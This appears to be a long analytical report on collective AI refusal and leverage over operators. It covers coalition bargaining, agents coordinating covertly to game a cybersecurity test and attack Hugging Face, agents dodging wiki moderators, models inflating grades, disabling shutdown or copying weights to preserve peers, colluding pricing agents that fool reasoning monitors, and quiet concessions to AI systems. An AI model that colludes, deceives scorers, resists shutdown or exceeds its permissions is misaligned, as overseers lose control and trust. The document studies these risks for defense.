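All of this assumes that each system cares only about its own payoff. If the ten were copies of one model with a shared goal, a copy that received the firm's offer would compare 6 with 50 and turn it down. In intermediate cases, a system values the other members' gains at a fraction *a* of its own, so staying in the coalition is worth 5 + 45*a* to it. The firm has to offer more than 9.5 when *a* = 0.1 and more than 50 when *a* = 1, at which point it might as well settle with the whole coalition.

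Carlsmith expects copies of one model to be more likely than different models to share long-term goals, but doesn't take this for granted. Each copy might want power for itself, as each clone of a psychopathic egoist would. A firm could probably get one such copy to betray the rest by offering it a reward.

### What a joint refusal requires

According to Carlsmith, anyone who predicts joint power-seeking has to explain why all the systems are misaligned, how they manage to coordinate, and why it would be in their interest. The systems must also prefer it to other arrangements, including cooperation with people who would keep a real share of power. Carlsmith compares this with asking why a large group of people doesn't get together to steal the belongings of a man named Bob. Ethics and the law are part of the answer, but the group would also be hard to organize, each member's share would be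 small, and there may be no reason to pick Bob.

The requirement that every system be misaligned is easier to meet when the systems' behavior is correlated. If each of ten systems independently had an 80 percent chance of refusing, all ten would refuse only 11 percent of the time. If all ten ran on the same weights and met the same situation, the figure could be close to 80 percent. Carlsmith thinks some of this correlation would persist between fine-tuned versions, between generations of a model, and even between models that different companies trained with similar techniques. Contracting with ten providers may therefore give the firm far fewer than ten independent chances of finding a system that won't refuse.

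Systems with different goals seem to have less reason to refuse together. One might want more compute, another might want to avoid retraining, and a third might want the firm to keep its old tests. A joint demand has to include something for each of them, so the firm has to concede more and is more likely to reject it. They could ask for less, but then each would get less.

Whether the systems can coordinate depends partly on how the organization uses them. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* argues that collusion is harder when there are more participants, when their knowledge, abilities and roles are more diverse, and when their roles are more adversarial, as with auditors and competitors. But dividing the work into different roles carries a risk, because systems in different roles are often complements, and a single complement can stop the work without any coalition. The payments firm would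 do better to use systems with different training and have them check one another, while making sure that each could take over the others' tasks.

Systems can also coordinate without exchanging messages, if each can guess what the others will do. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of two agents who must each choose a number between 1 and 100 without communicating. If they want to match, they do best to choose a number that stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. The date on which a firm announces that it will retire its current agents could be a focal point for a strike. Copies of one model may find this easier because they tend to reason alike. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tests such copies in one-shot games without communication. In one example, both agents choose the same option and get payoffs of 3 and 2, while the equilibrium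 in which each chooses at random would give them an average of 1.2 each. But reasoning alike can be a handicap when the agents need to take different roles. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) examines a further difficulty for agents from separate developers. The wording of a task can give them useful cues, but it can also suggest competing strategies, and agents that don't choose consistently between them coordinate worse. Giving all the agents the same short statement of general coordination principles helped. A strike mostly requires the systems to do the same thing, but they would still have to settle on the same moment and the same demand.

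The threshold makes collective refusal hard to start. In the example with fixed capacity, the first five refusals achieve nothing and expose those systems to retraining, while the sixth creates a shortfall. No system has a reason to go first unless it expects at least five others to follow. Once five have stopped for whatever reason, a sixth that had been working normally may benefit from refusing too. Carlsmith describes a similar case on a larger scale, in which AI systems that had made no plan together join a rebellion already under way because they expect to share in the gains.

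### Would they side with each other or with people?

In July 2025, several people who study AI risk debated whether misaligned systems would ally with each other or with humans. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had written a critique of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which misaligned AI systems take over the world. Daniel Kokotajlo (2025), who co-wrote the scenario, reposted the critique with comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, and others joined in.

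Lukas Finnveden, who has written about making deals with AI systems, argued that several misaligned superintelligences (systems far more capable than people) would probably be willing and able to overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils. A commenter called GideonF doubted this, because one of three such systems might do better by helping people defeat the other two in return for, say, 80 percent of all future resources than by accepting a three-way split. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, replied that people could neither enforce such a deal nor verify that the system meant to keep it. Ruthenis added that if people asked the system for tools to check its honesty, it would supply tools that didn't work.

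Tom Davidson, a researcher on the risks of AI takeover, asked why AI systems would collude with each other rather than with some group of people. A single faction that sided with humans could report all the others, and humans can make their offers openly. Davidson also thought human promises might be more credible, because people can bind themselves through legal institutions. An AI system that plans to break the law and deceive people gives the other conspirators little reason to trust it. Davidson noted that the winning faction in a revolution often turns on itself afterward.

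Finnveden favored offering the systems deals but did not expect deals to prevent a takeover reliably. Finnveden thought the systems would probably find some way to communicate, and that they might not need to trust each other if they could arrange for each to keep some bargaining power after the takeover. People seemed unlikely to make a credible offer of a large share of the future, and Finnveden put the chance that they would below 50 percent even if the offer would avert a takeover. Once the systems passed some level of ability, people would also be unable to judge which faction was telling the truth.

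Davidson answered that a few people would be enough to make an offer and that some systems would settle for a small share. But Davidson accepted that superintelligent systems would eventually become good at making useful deals, while humans might not. Kokotajlo asked Davidson to write a five-page scenario showing how people could win this way.

Much of the disagreement comes from the size of the stakes. A payments firm can offer a defecting system another year of use instead of a share of the future, and it can see within hours whether that system has gone back to work. Davidson's argument is therefore stronger for a firm than for humanity. Finnveden's point about judging factions still applies, since a firm without engineers may need one AI system to check whether another is lying.

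*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that powerful systems might ally even if they were hostile to each other. Its main argument requires only that the powerful can talk to each other faster and more often than they talk to the weak. It also describes two more exotic possibilities. Very good reasoners might converge on the same methods and so predict each other's choices, or they might jointly build a successor that pursued a weighted mix of all their goals.

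In the essay's example, a member of a tribe tries to play two colonizing nations against each other. The nations hate each other more than they dislike the tribe, and one of them seriously considers the tribe's offer. But it meets its rival many times before it next meets the tribe. It hints at the offer to gain an advantage in another dispute, and the rival works out what is going on and makes a better offer than the tribe could. One reader objected that partially aligned systems would instead rally around humanity, as the Allies rallied around democracy in the Second World War, and that misaligned systems would form a coalition only in response.

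At the payments firm, agents that work on the same code might exchange messages hundreds of times a day, while a manager writes to them once a week. In that respect the firm resembles the tribe. But the colonizers could also offer each other trade and treaties. Coding agents have less to offer each other, though one that reviews another's work could agree to approve it. The firm also decides which agents can exchange messages, and it can make its own offers to each agent separately and often.

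### When rivals' biases cancel

Misaligned systems might serve a user well if they compete. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) consider a doctor who takes advice from several AI models, each biased toward one manufacturer's drugs. If every manufacturer has such a model, the biases cancel out on average.

More generally, let *u* be what the user wants and *U*ᵢ what model *i* wants. The theory requires that some weighted combination of the models' goals comes close to the user's:

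w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + c ≈ u

The weights cannot be negative, and *c* is a constant. No single model has to be well aligned. In the simplest version, the user tries all the models and works only with the one that serves her best. Collina and colleagues prove that in equilibrium she does about as well as she would with a perfectly aligned model.

If the user is doing worse than she could, better advice would raise *u*, and so would raise the weighted combination of the models' goals. At least one model must then gain from the change. That model could offer the better advice itself, and the user would choose it, so the original situation was not an equilibrium.

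Collina and colleagues also tested whether the required condition is realistic. They had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios under one prompt representing the human user and 100 reworded versions representing imperfectly aligned AI systems. The best weighted combination of the reworded versions matched the "human" judgments substantially better than any single version. They found the same pattern with film ratings and real answers to opinion surveys.

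The result has two limits for an organization facing a coalition. First, the equilibrium rules out gains from one model changing its behavior alone, but not gains from several models agreeing to change together. Second, biases can cancel only if they differ. If one model's objective is *u* + *b* and another's is *u* − *b*, their average is *u*. If both objectives are *u* + *b*, where *b* is freedom from retraining, every average of the two still contains *b*. Competition therefore protects the firm least against demands that all its systems share, which are also the easiest for a coalition to agree on.

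### Deals with early misaligned systems

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (June 2025) proposes paying misaligned AI systems to defect. The proposal is aimed at AI companies and at misaligned systems that plan strategically, have less than a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future, and expect a more capable successor to replace them soon.

An AI system could help its successor take power and hope for a reward, or it could help people. Redwood Research thinks people have a large advantage because they already exist and can negotiate openly, while the successor can't yet promise anything. People may also need to win over only a few systems, whereas the defenders of a besieged city might have to buy off every resident who could open a gate.

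The company would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the system's interests. In return, the system would reveal how it is misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research, and disclose security weaknesses and the signals its copies use to collude. Most of the money would stay invested until people had better tools for checking whether the system had kept its side of the deal. Alexa Pan of Redwood Research told Transformer, in *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, that it doesn't matter whether the system has inner experiences as long as it responds to incentives.

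A system that shares its successor's goals would have little reason to accept. Redwood Research suggests that companies could make shared goals less likely by changing major parts of the training, such as the data, between generations.

The main difficulty is that the system may not believe the company will deliver what it offers. The system isn't a legal person, so it can't sue. Companies also tell models false things during tests and sometimes train them on invented documents, so the offer itself might be fake. And negotiating reveals that the system is misaligned, which the company will still know if the talks fail. By default, the system won't remember the talks.

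A company can offer more to make up for these doubts, but only to a point. In the earlier example, a system that would defect for a guaranteed 6 would need a promise of 24 if it saw only a 25 percent chance that the company would keep its word. At 12 percent it would need 50, as much as the whole coalition was asking for. Very large promises are also harder to believe, so the company would have to offer even more.

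With a foundation, the system has to trust the trustees rather than the company. Redwood Research also suggests paying at once for improvements that people can check immediately, and agreeing never to lie to a model when its prompt contains a special marker that only the company can produce. People also have doubts about the system, because they can't easily tell whether it has stopped its sabotage. The delayed payment is partly meant to address this by giving the system a stake in a future where people are still in charge, but a system that strongly prefers resources now to resources later would not find it attractive.

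Breaking a strike at the payments firm should be easier than getting a confession by offering a reward. The firm can see whether a system has returned to work and can give the reward in small steps, such as keeping the system in use for another week for each week it works, so neither side has to trust the other for long.

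## Have AI systems coordinated against the wishes of the people running them?

No AI systems are known to have gone on strike. But in July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on another company.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the incident from the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their work. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. OpenAI gave them access to its offices and data for six days.

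The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each task names a program and a flaw in it that the agent has to use to retrieve hidden data called a flag. By accident, an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible. On the evening of July 8, an agent with an impossible task noticed that other agents were using the same library of software packages and left a request for help where they could see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

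OpenAI had already erased one such message board when it replaced the shared library on July 6, two days after heavy traffic from agents caused an outage. On July 8, new agents set up two more boards about five hours apart. The agent that started the second one, which became the main board, did not know about the first. Deleting messages, like deleting an agent's notes, does little good if the same model will do the same thing again in the same situation.

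About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were instances of one unreleased research model, and about 5 percent were instances of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. This split doesn't show which model was more likely to take part, since it also depends on how many agents of each kind OpenAI started. Both models came from OpenAI, so the incident is evidence about copies of one model and a closely related model, but not about systems from rival providers.

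### What the agents wanted

Within hours, the agents on the board had found a way to work out the correct flag for any task. They could have submitted the flags and received a perfect score. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. They spent days trying to deceive this scorer, though OpenAI was not using one.

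They attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, mainly because they hoped to learn how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and an agent could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
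| To find solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| To see what was there | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment or a share of the work | 25 |
| To reset the program the agent had to exploit | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

Almost all of these agents expected the attack to help with their own tasks, and only about a fifth mentioned helping others. The test had given them a common aim, so they did not need to negotiate one. In many other cases, though, agents shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks. One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain settings, which might explain why they accepted requests from strangers so readily. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate this possibility.

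### How they divided the work

Ten hours after the board started, another agent took over the research of the board's founder. It had the same impossible task as the founder but a much larger budget. It complained of "too many duplicate efforts" and began handing out assignments. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that traced back to this organizer. Other agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face and assigned participants to separate "lanes".

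The agents also made rules for sharing resources. An agent could own a shared file, ask the others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case an owner stopped responding, so a teammate announced a countdown and, when no veto came, did the owner's job. The owner thanked it after returning. The rules often worked less well. An agent with a riskier plan gave the others about 40 seconds to object and then went ahead. Another asked everyone to hold off, but someone changed its work anyway, and it suspected a reckless or malicious peer. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents began signing messages cryptographically, but at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

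Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. The organizer had long-running agents recruit others that had little budget left. One agent agreed to an experiment that might crash it permanently, and it never reported back. The others then warned everyone not to repeat it. Another agent promised to take part in a different experiment but later tried to put it off for two hours. A fellow agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the reluctant agent could no longer pass its own task and that the result would help hundreds of others. The reluctant agent apparently then took part.

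Many of these volunteers thought they had little to lose, because the agents believed that anyone who had already seen the worked-out flag would fail. One agent that had seen it reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." This fits the earlier calculation in which a system that expects to lose everything anyway will accept almost any chance of success. Another agent, which expected to pass, had proposed an experiment that several others had tried. It dropped the experiment minutes before submitting its own work, because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed what the group would learn.

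### Who refused, and who told a human?

More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack joined in quickly. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that its task was impossible and its peers were taking part in the attack, so "We should continue."

At least one agent concluded that the activity was malicious and refused to take part. Another kept using stolen credentials but chose not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. Ethical objections rarely changed what the agents did, but the group enforced one when a third agent asked the board for permission to email a researcher and request access to private data. One of the attack's leading participants vetoed the email because it would have crossed into social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the third agent obeyed.

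No agent alerted a person, and the investigators' search found only three to six that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had a 1 in 400 chance of alerting someone, the chance that none would do so would have been only about 5 percent. The 10 percent chance of reporting assumed for each coalition member in the earlier example therefore looks far too optimistic for these agents. But this calculation treats their choices as independent. Copies of one model tend to decide alike, so their silence is much weaker evidence than the silence of 1,200 unrelated agents would be. An agent with an obvious way to reach a human might also have behaved differently.

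The investigation has some unusual weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues had so much data that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it, although instances of that model had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that went unnoticed for some time, often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and could have misled them deliberately. Greenblatt has called the exercise a "slop-vestigation", according to *How good are slop-vestigators*. The investigators also could not run the research model themselves, and their records cover a little over 90 percent of the activity on the main board. In a footnote, they say that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators affected some judgment calls in the drafting, though they stand by their conclusions.

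### How far was this from a strike?

The agents broke rules to get a passing score, but they didn't withhold work or demand anything from OpenAI. They therefore had no bargaining position, and the incident can't show whether such a group would stay united in a dispute.

Sharing information is also much easier to sustain than a strike, because an agent that tells 1,000 others how to cheat can still cheat on its own task. A strike can fail if the employer pays one member to defect, but nobody offered these agents a reward for defecting. The experiments that put an agent's own task at risk come closest to testing loyalty, but most of the agents that volunteered for them thought their own tasks were already lost.

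The agents on the board would also have been too few to have much leverage. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents. If there were at least 20,000, those on the board made up no more than 6 percent, and an employer that needed only some of its agents could have carried on with the rest. The low share is less reassuring than it seems, because most of the other agents probably never found the board, and nearly all the agents that did find it took part.

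The incident weakens one common reason for doubting that AI systems could form a coalition, which is that they would have trouble organizing. These agents had no prior plan and no approved way to talk, and most had different tasks, but they found each other, agreed on rules and settled on leaders within about a day. Carlsmith's other two requirements are that the systems are misaligned in compatible ways and that joining serves their interests. Both held here mainly because OpenAI had given a great many copies the same kind of test.

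The attack faded after a large share of the agents on the board, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment early on July 12. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents shut them down. Whoever runs the agents can usually do this, but an organization that depends on them loses more by doing so. OpenAI stood to lose some test results. The payments firm could stop its agents just as quickly, but would then lose $2 million a day.

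### A second message board

In September 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen reported that OpenAI agents had used a public website in the same way that spring. Willison (2026) recounts in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that the agents began posting links on a dormant German wiki for software developers on May 24. A human moderator removed them on June 2. The agents returned two weeks later and made about 13,000 edits in a week.

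Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the agents posted 18,000 messages in total over six weeks, under 3,700 names they chose themselves. OpenAI confirmed the agents were its own. It had given them difficult research questions and permission to read the web but not to post on it, according to *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites*. Willison infers from the messages that the tasks had a time limit, so an agent could save time by using an answer another had already found.

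On June 19, the agents noticed that a moderator was deleting their pages in alphabetical order and began making spare copies with names near the end of the alphabet. This is a small example of agents working together to keep a means of communication that a person was trying to remove, although that person was a volunteer on a website, not their operator. The activity fell sharply within a day of OpenAI finding out, probably because the company intervened, according to the report passage quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 472*.

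The evidence is weaker than for the July incident, because the researchers had only the posts and none of the agents' private reasoning. The number of names doesn't establish how many agents there were, or whether they were all copies of one model. The agents' aim again came from their tasks, and they again made no demands. The wiki mainly shows that the July incident was not isolated. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers kept finding more sites where agents had gathered.

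Willison also quotes a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks without disclosing it. The company denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation, and Clark reports that OpenAI is working on rules for when to share such incidents. Those rules matter to a firm that rents its agents from a provider, because the provider may be the only one that can see whether copies of the model have been coordinating elsewhere.

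### Would one model protect another?

An AI system might also help another without exchanging messages with it. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested eight models from six companies on routine tasks in which following instructions would lead to the shutdown of another AI. The models were OpenAI's GPT 5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and three Chinese models, GLM 4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1.

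In one scenario, a model grades 20 answers by another AI, which will be retired if it scores too low. The answers are bad enough that an honest grader would fail it. In another, the model moves files off a server that is about to close, with instructions to move only those updated in 2025 or later. The other AI's weights are on the server and date from 2024, so an obedient model would leave them behind. The model has no instructions to protect the other AI in either scenario. Before or during the job, it receives a record of how well it and the other AI worked together in the past, with a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

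All eight models sometimes protected the other AI by inflating its grades, disabling the shutdown mechanism, copying its weights to another server, or following the rules only when they appeared to be under observation. The rate reached 99 percent in some conditions. It was higher when the other AI had been cooperative, but models sometimes protected an uncooperative AI too. The open refusals mentioned earlier came mainly from the two Claude models, which sometimes considered the shutdown unethical.

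The presence of another AI can also change how a model treats its own shutdown, as the earlier result for Gemini 3 Pro suggested. Yang tested this in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* with GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3. GPT-4o acted to preserve itself in 43 percent of runs when the scenario mentioned another AI, compared with 1 percent when it did not. For Gemini 3 Flash, the share rose from 2 to 83 percent. The effect was not universal, and Yang sorts the models' behavior into three profiles: strategic resistance, refusal on principle and full compliance.

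An independent replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, tested five of the original eight models. It confirmed that models protect other AIs, especially cooperative ones, but did not reproduce the exact rates. Its figures for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the published ones by more than 20 percentage points. Potter and colleagues also got different results when they reran that model with the same set-up, possibly because Google had changed the model. Figures such as 99 percent are therefore best read as results for one version of a model in one scenario. Both studies also used a smaller AI model to score some of the behavior, which may have introduced errors.

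In its most important test, the replication replaced the other AI with a human employee who would be fired for a low grade. The four models tested protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI. They may simply avoid harming a colleague, whether by softening a bad review or by saving files they were supposed to abandon. This is still a problem for an employer that wants honest grades, but it's a poor basis for a coalition against people, since the same inclination would lead a model to protect the people a strike would hurt.

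It is also unclear whether the behavior will increase as models become more capable. Larger Qwen3.5 models generally did it less, though it did not decline steadily with size. More reasoning increased it in Gemini 3 Flash and reduced it in Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2.

Because models from six companies behaved in similar ways, switching providers may not remove the tendency. But these experiments did not involve coordination between providers. In each run, one model acted alone, and the other AI was present only as a set of answers, a file of weights and a record of past work. The acting model didn't have to trust anyone and received nothing in return. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the research center behind the study, stresses that "peer-preservation" is only a label for the behavior and does not imply genuine intent.

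The practical risk is greatest when one AI system helps decide whether to replace another. Suppose the payments firm asks a model to compare its current agents with a rival. If the model inflates the current agents' scores, the firm may conclude that no rival is good enough and overestimate the cost of replacing the agents. This would give the agents more leverage than the facts justify, even if they did nothing to get it.

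### Sellers that don't undercut each other

AI systems that can replace each other gain leverage only if none of them undercuts the rest. Sellers that want to keep prices high have the same problem, and researchers have run many experiments with language-model agents as the sellers. These experiments are the closest available evidence on joint bargaining.

Suppose *n* sellers offer the same product, buyers choose the cheapest, and the sellers could earn 20 a day between them by all charging a high price. Each then earns 20/*n*. A seller that cuts its price slightly can take almost the whole 20 for a day, but if the others respond by dropping their prices to cost, nobody earns anything after that. Let δ be the value to a seller of one unit of profit tomorrow, measured in today's profit. Keeping the price high is worth (20/*n*)/(1 − δ), and undercutting is worth 20, so the high price can last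 only if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

Each seller has to be more patient when there are more sellers. With two, δ must be at least 0.5, and with five it must be at least 0.8.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that language-model agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions had a large effect on prices. To find out why prices were high, the researchers inserted worries about a price war into an agent's reasoning and reran the experiment from that point. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), prices then rose significantly, which suggests that fear of retaliation helped to keep them high. The agents also tended to follow a competitor's price increases and cuts.

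When the consultancy Keystone used the same model of demand with GPT-4o and o3-mini, however, prices settled at the competitive level. Keystone ran only eight trials with each AI model, but its result and the importance of wording both suggest that high prices are far from inevitable.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), Keppo, Li and colleagues measured how differences among the sellers affect prices. They built most of their agents on the open model DeepSeek-R1 and used instructions to make agents patient or shortsighted.

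| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| One patient agent and one shortsighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with more market data than the other | 7% |
| A patient agent and a simpler learning program | 2% to 8% |

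The first four rows fit the theory, except for the rise from two to three sellers. Even agents built on the same model could barely keep prices up once there were five of them. The 1,200 agents on the message board behaved very differently, probably because a seller gains by undercutting the others, whereas an agent usually doesn't gain by keeping a useful discovery to itself.

The rows on mixed sellers matter for an organization that wants independent suppliers. Pairing a large model with a smaller one gave almost no protection against coordination. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed, so the difference in ability seems to have helped them coordinate by making one the leader. Pairing a language model with a different kind of program worked much better, apparently because the program did not respond to the language model's attempts to signal cooperation. Keppo and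 colleagues note that earlier studies mostly used identical or nearly identical agents, so it is much less certain how models from rival providers would behave together. Those models differ more than two sizes of one model do, but they have learned from much of the same text and can read each other's signals.

How a firm sets up its agents may matter as much as which model it chooses. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied the market in the example above, where the cheapest seller takes every customer and most ordinary pricing programs end up close to cost. Language-model agents kept prices high against copies of themselves when they chose a new price every round and could see the full history of their rivals' prices. When they worked from summaries of their own profits and updated their pricing only periodically, prices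 between copies moved toward the competitive level. In markets that mixed the two designs, one agent sometimes held its price high while the other repeatedly undercut it slightly, and both still charged above cost.

Agents that can talk to each other may collude openly. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, Grok 4 suggested that the sellers take turns ("Let's rotate who gets the high bid") and told the others what to ask for.

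There are two reasons not to treat these sellers as a model of a strike. First, they were not clearly acting against their owners' wishes. An agent told to make money is doing its job when it keeps prices high, and the customers pay for it. Second, the high prices are sustained by retaliation, which is possible only if the sellers keep dealing with each other. In the earlier example of ten refusing systems, the nine that keep refusing can't punish a defector unless they still deal with it in some other way, such as reviewing its code. Price experiments therefore probably overstate how well a single strike would hold together, but they are a better guide to a long relationship in which several systems make small demands year after year.

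Reading the agents' reasoning does not reliably catch this behavior. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) compared what nine models wrote about their pricing with what drove it, in markets with two and three sellers. The model that colluded most reported its cooperative intentions accurately but misdescribed how it arrived at its prices. The model that described its own decisions most accurately also kept prices above the competitive level.

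Direct intervention worked better, but no single method worked for every model. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez had an overseer either record the agents' prices, ask for one revision, or veto prices. Vetoes brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices down to the competitive level, and requests for revision pushed DeepSeek-Chat V3's prices below that level. GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices above the competitive level under all three methods. An organization that uses models from several providers would have to test its oversight on each model.

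## How could a system obtain concessions, and how can an organization refuse them?

A system with leverage can obtain concessions by stating a demand and a threat. It can also obtain them without asking, because managers fear what a change might break or because people who like the system ask on its behalf. In the best-documented concession to date, users made all the demands.

### Asking openly

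Suppose the payments firm's agents write to its managers that they will stop releasing changes on Friday unless the firm keeps them for three more years. The message reveals that the agents are misaligned. It also reveals what they would settle for, which the firm and the provider would not learn from a system that simply worked badly.

Such a demand works best when the firm has little time to prepare a replacement. But a firm that gives in will soon start looking for one. The agents would therefore do better to ask for something the firm can't easily take back, such as sole custody of the release keys. A three-year contract wouldn't help them, because the firm could go on paying the provider and stop using the agents.

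### Concessions that nobody asks for

Suppose the agents make no demand. The provider offers to retrain them so that they stop resisting stricter tests, and the operations manager has to decide when. Retraining has a 10 percent chance of causing a ten-day stoppage, which at $2 million a day is an expected cost of $2 million. The improvement is worth $300,000 a month, or $3.6 million over a year, so the firm should go ahead. But the manager's bonus depends on the current quarter, in which the improvement would bring in only $900,000, so the manager puts off retraining every quarter. After two years, the firm has missed $7.2 million in benefits, and the agents have avoided retraining without threatening anyone.

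The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions. Powerful people often get their way because others guess what they would object to and avoid it. Charles Lindblom argued in *The Market as Prison* (1982) that businesses have this kind of power over governments. If a reform makes investment less attractive, businesses invest and hire less, so politicians tend to drop it. Businesses don't have to threaten the government or even intend to punish it. The agents at the payments firm don't have to intend a stoppage either, as long as the manager fears one.

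These postponements are hard to recognize as concessions. A well-behaved system that was difficult to retrain would receive them too, so they aren't evidence of misalignment. A misaligned agent could also encourage them by writing reports that exaggerate the risks of a change, which would look much like honest caution. The firm's best defense is probably to fix retraining dates in advance and require any manager who wants a delay to write down the reason and get approval from someone whose pay doesn't depend on the quarter's results.

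### Pressure through people

The blog post about AI picket lines mentioned earlier describes an AI that persuades a few well-known bloggers to spread its complaint. The AI accuses a named person at the AI company of lying to it about something important, and says the company rejected its attempts to negotiate. It asks readers to boycott the company until they can confirm that the company has disciplined that person. The author thought this might be nearly feasible within a year.

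Backups are much less useful against this strategy. The company can restore a copy of the model from before the dispute, but the bloggers and their readers will still remember the complaint. They would have to decide whether to believe it, though, and the company would hold most of the records.

The post leaves open whether people should honor an AI's request for a boycott. A boycott might improve the treatment of AI systems or push a reckless company to slow down, but an AI might also use one to resist a plan to correct its goals. The first boycott would probably lead companies to train later models to be more subservient. That would be good if people want AI systems to accept correction, but bad if people want these systems to act on their own moral principles.

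### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, on the day it released GPT-5. Users flooded an online question session with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and complained that GPT-5 was dumber, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). Altman agreed to let paying subscribers keep GPT-4o and said OpenAI would monitor their usage before deciding how long to offer it. The reversal took less than 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

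Affection for the model was only part of the reason for the protest. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyzes 1,482 of the protest's posts. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o, for example as a companion, and about 6 percent expressed both attachment and practical dependence. Some users had spent a long time learning the model's quirks and building their work around its answers, and one called its sudden removal "a huge blow to business". *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) studies a larger collection of posts. About 15 percent of those concerned people's experiences with the model, and another 15 percent concerned OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company.

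GPT-4o's training may have helped it stay in use, though nothing suggests that it was trying to. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*, a critic named Terre argued that training on human feedback had made the model prone to flattering users and mirroring their emotions, and that the model had shaped their behavior in ways that resisted its own retirement. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that research on attachment could explain the protest as grief rather than a judgment about lost abilities, but that doesn't account for the users whose work routines broke. If Terre is even partly right, a model can gain defenders without planning to, because training that rewards pleasing people may also make them unwilling to give the model up.

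The concession lasted about six months. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. The company said that some users had needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming, and that their feedback had since shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. A petition disputed the significance of this figure because ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically and free users couldn't select GPT-4o.

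This time the protests failed. A petition to keep the model passed 20,000 signatures, and about 30 people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters two weeks after the retirement. 量子位 describes how the campaign's demands shrank. The protesters first wanted the model back, then wanted OpenAI to stop secretly substituting another model in sensitive conversations, and later asked it to release the weights. By July 2026, one group was asking OpenAI at least to promise not to delete them. OpenAI had not responded by October, and the model's return in August 2025 was still the campaign's only victory.

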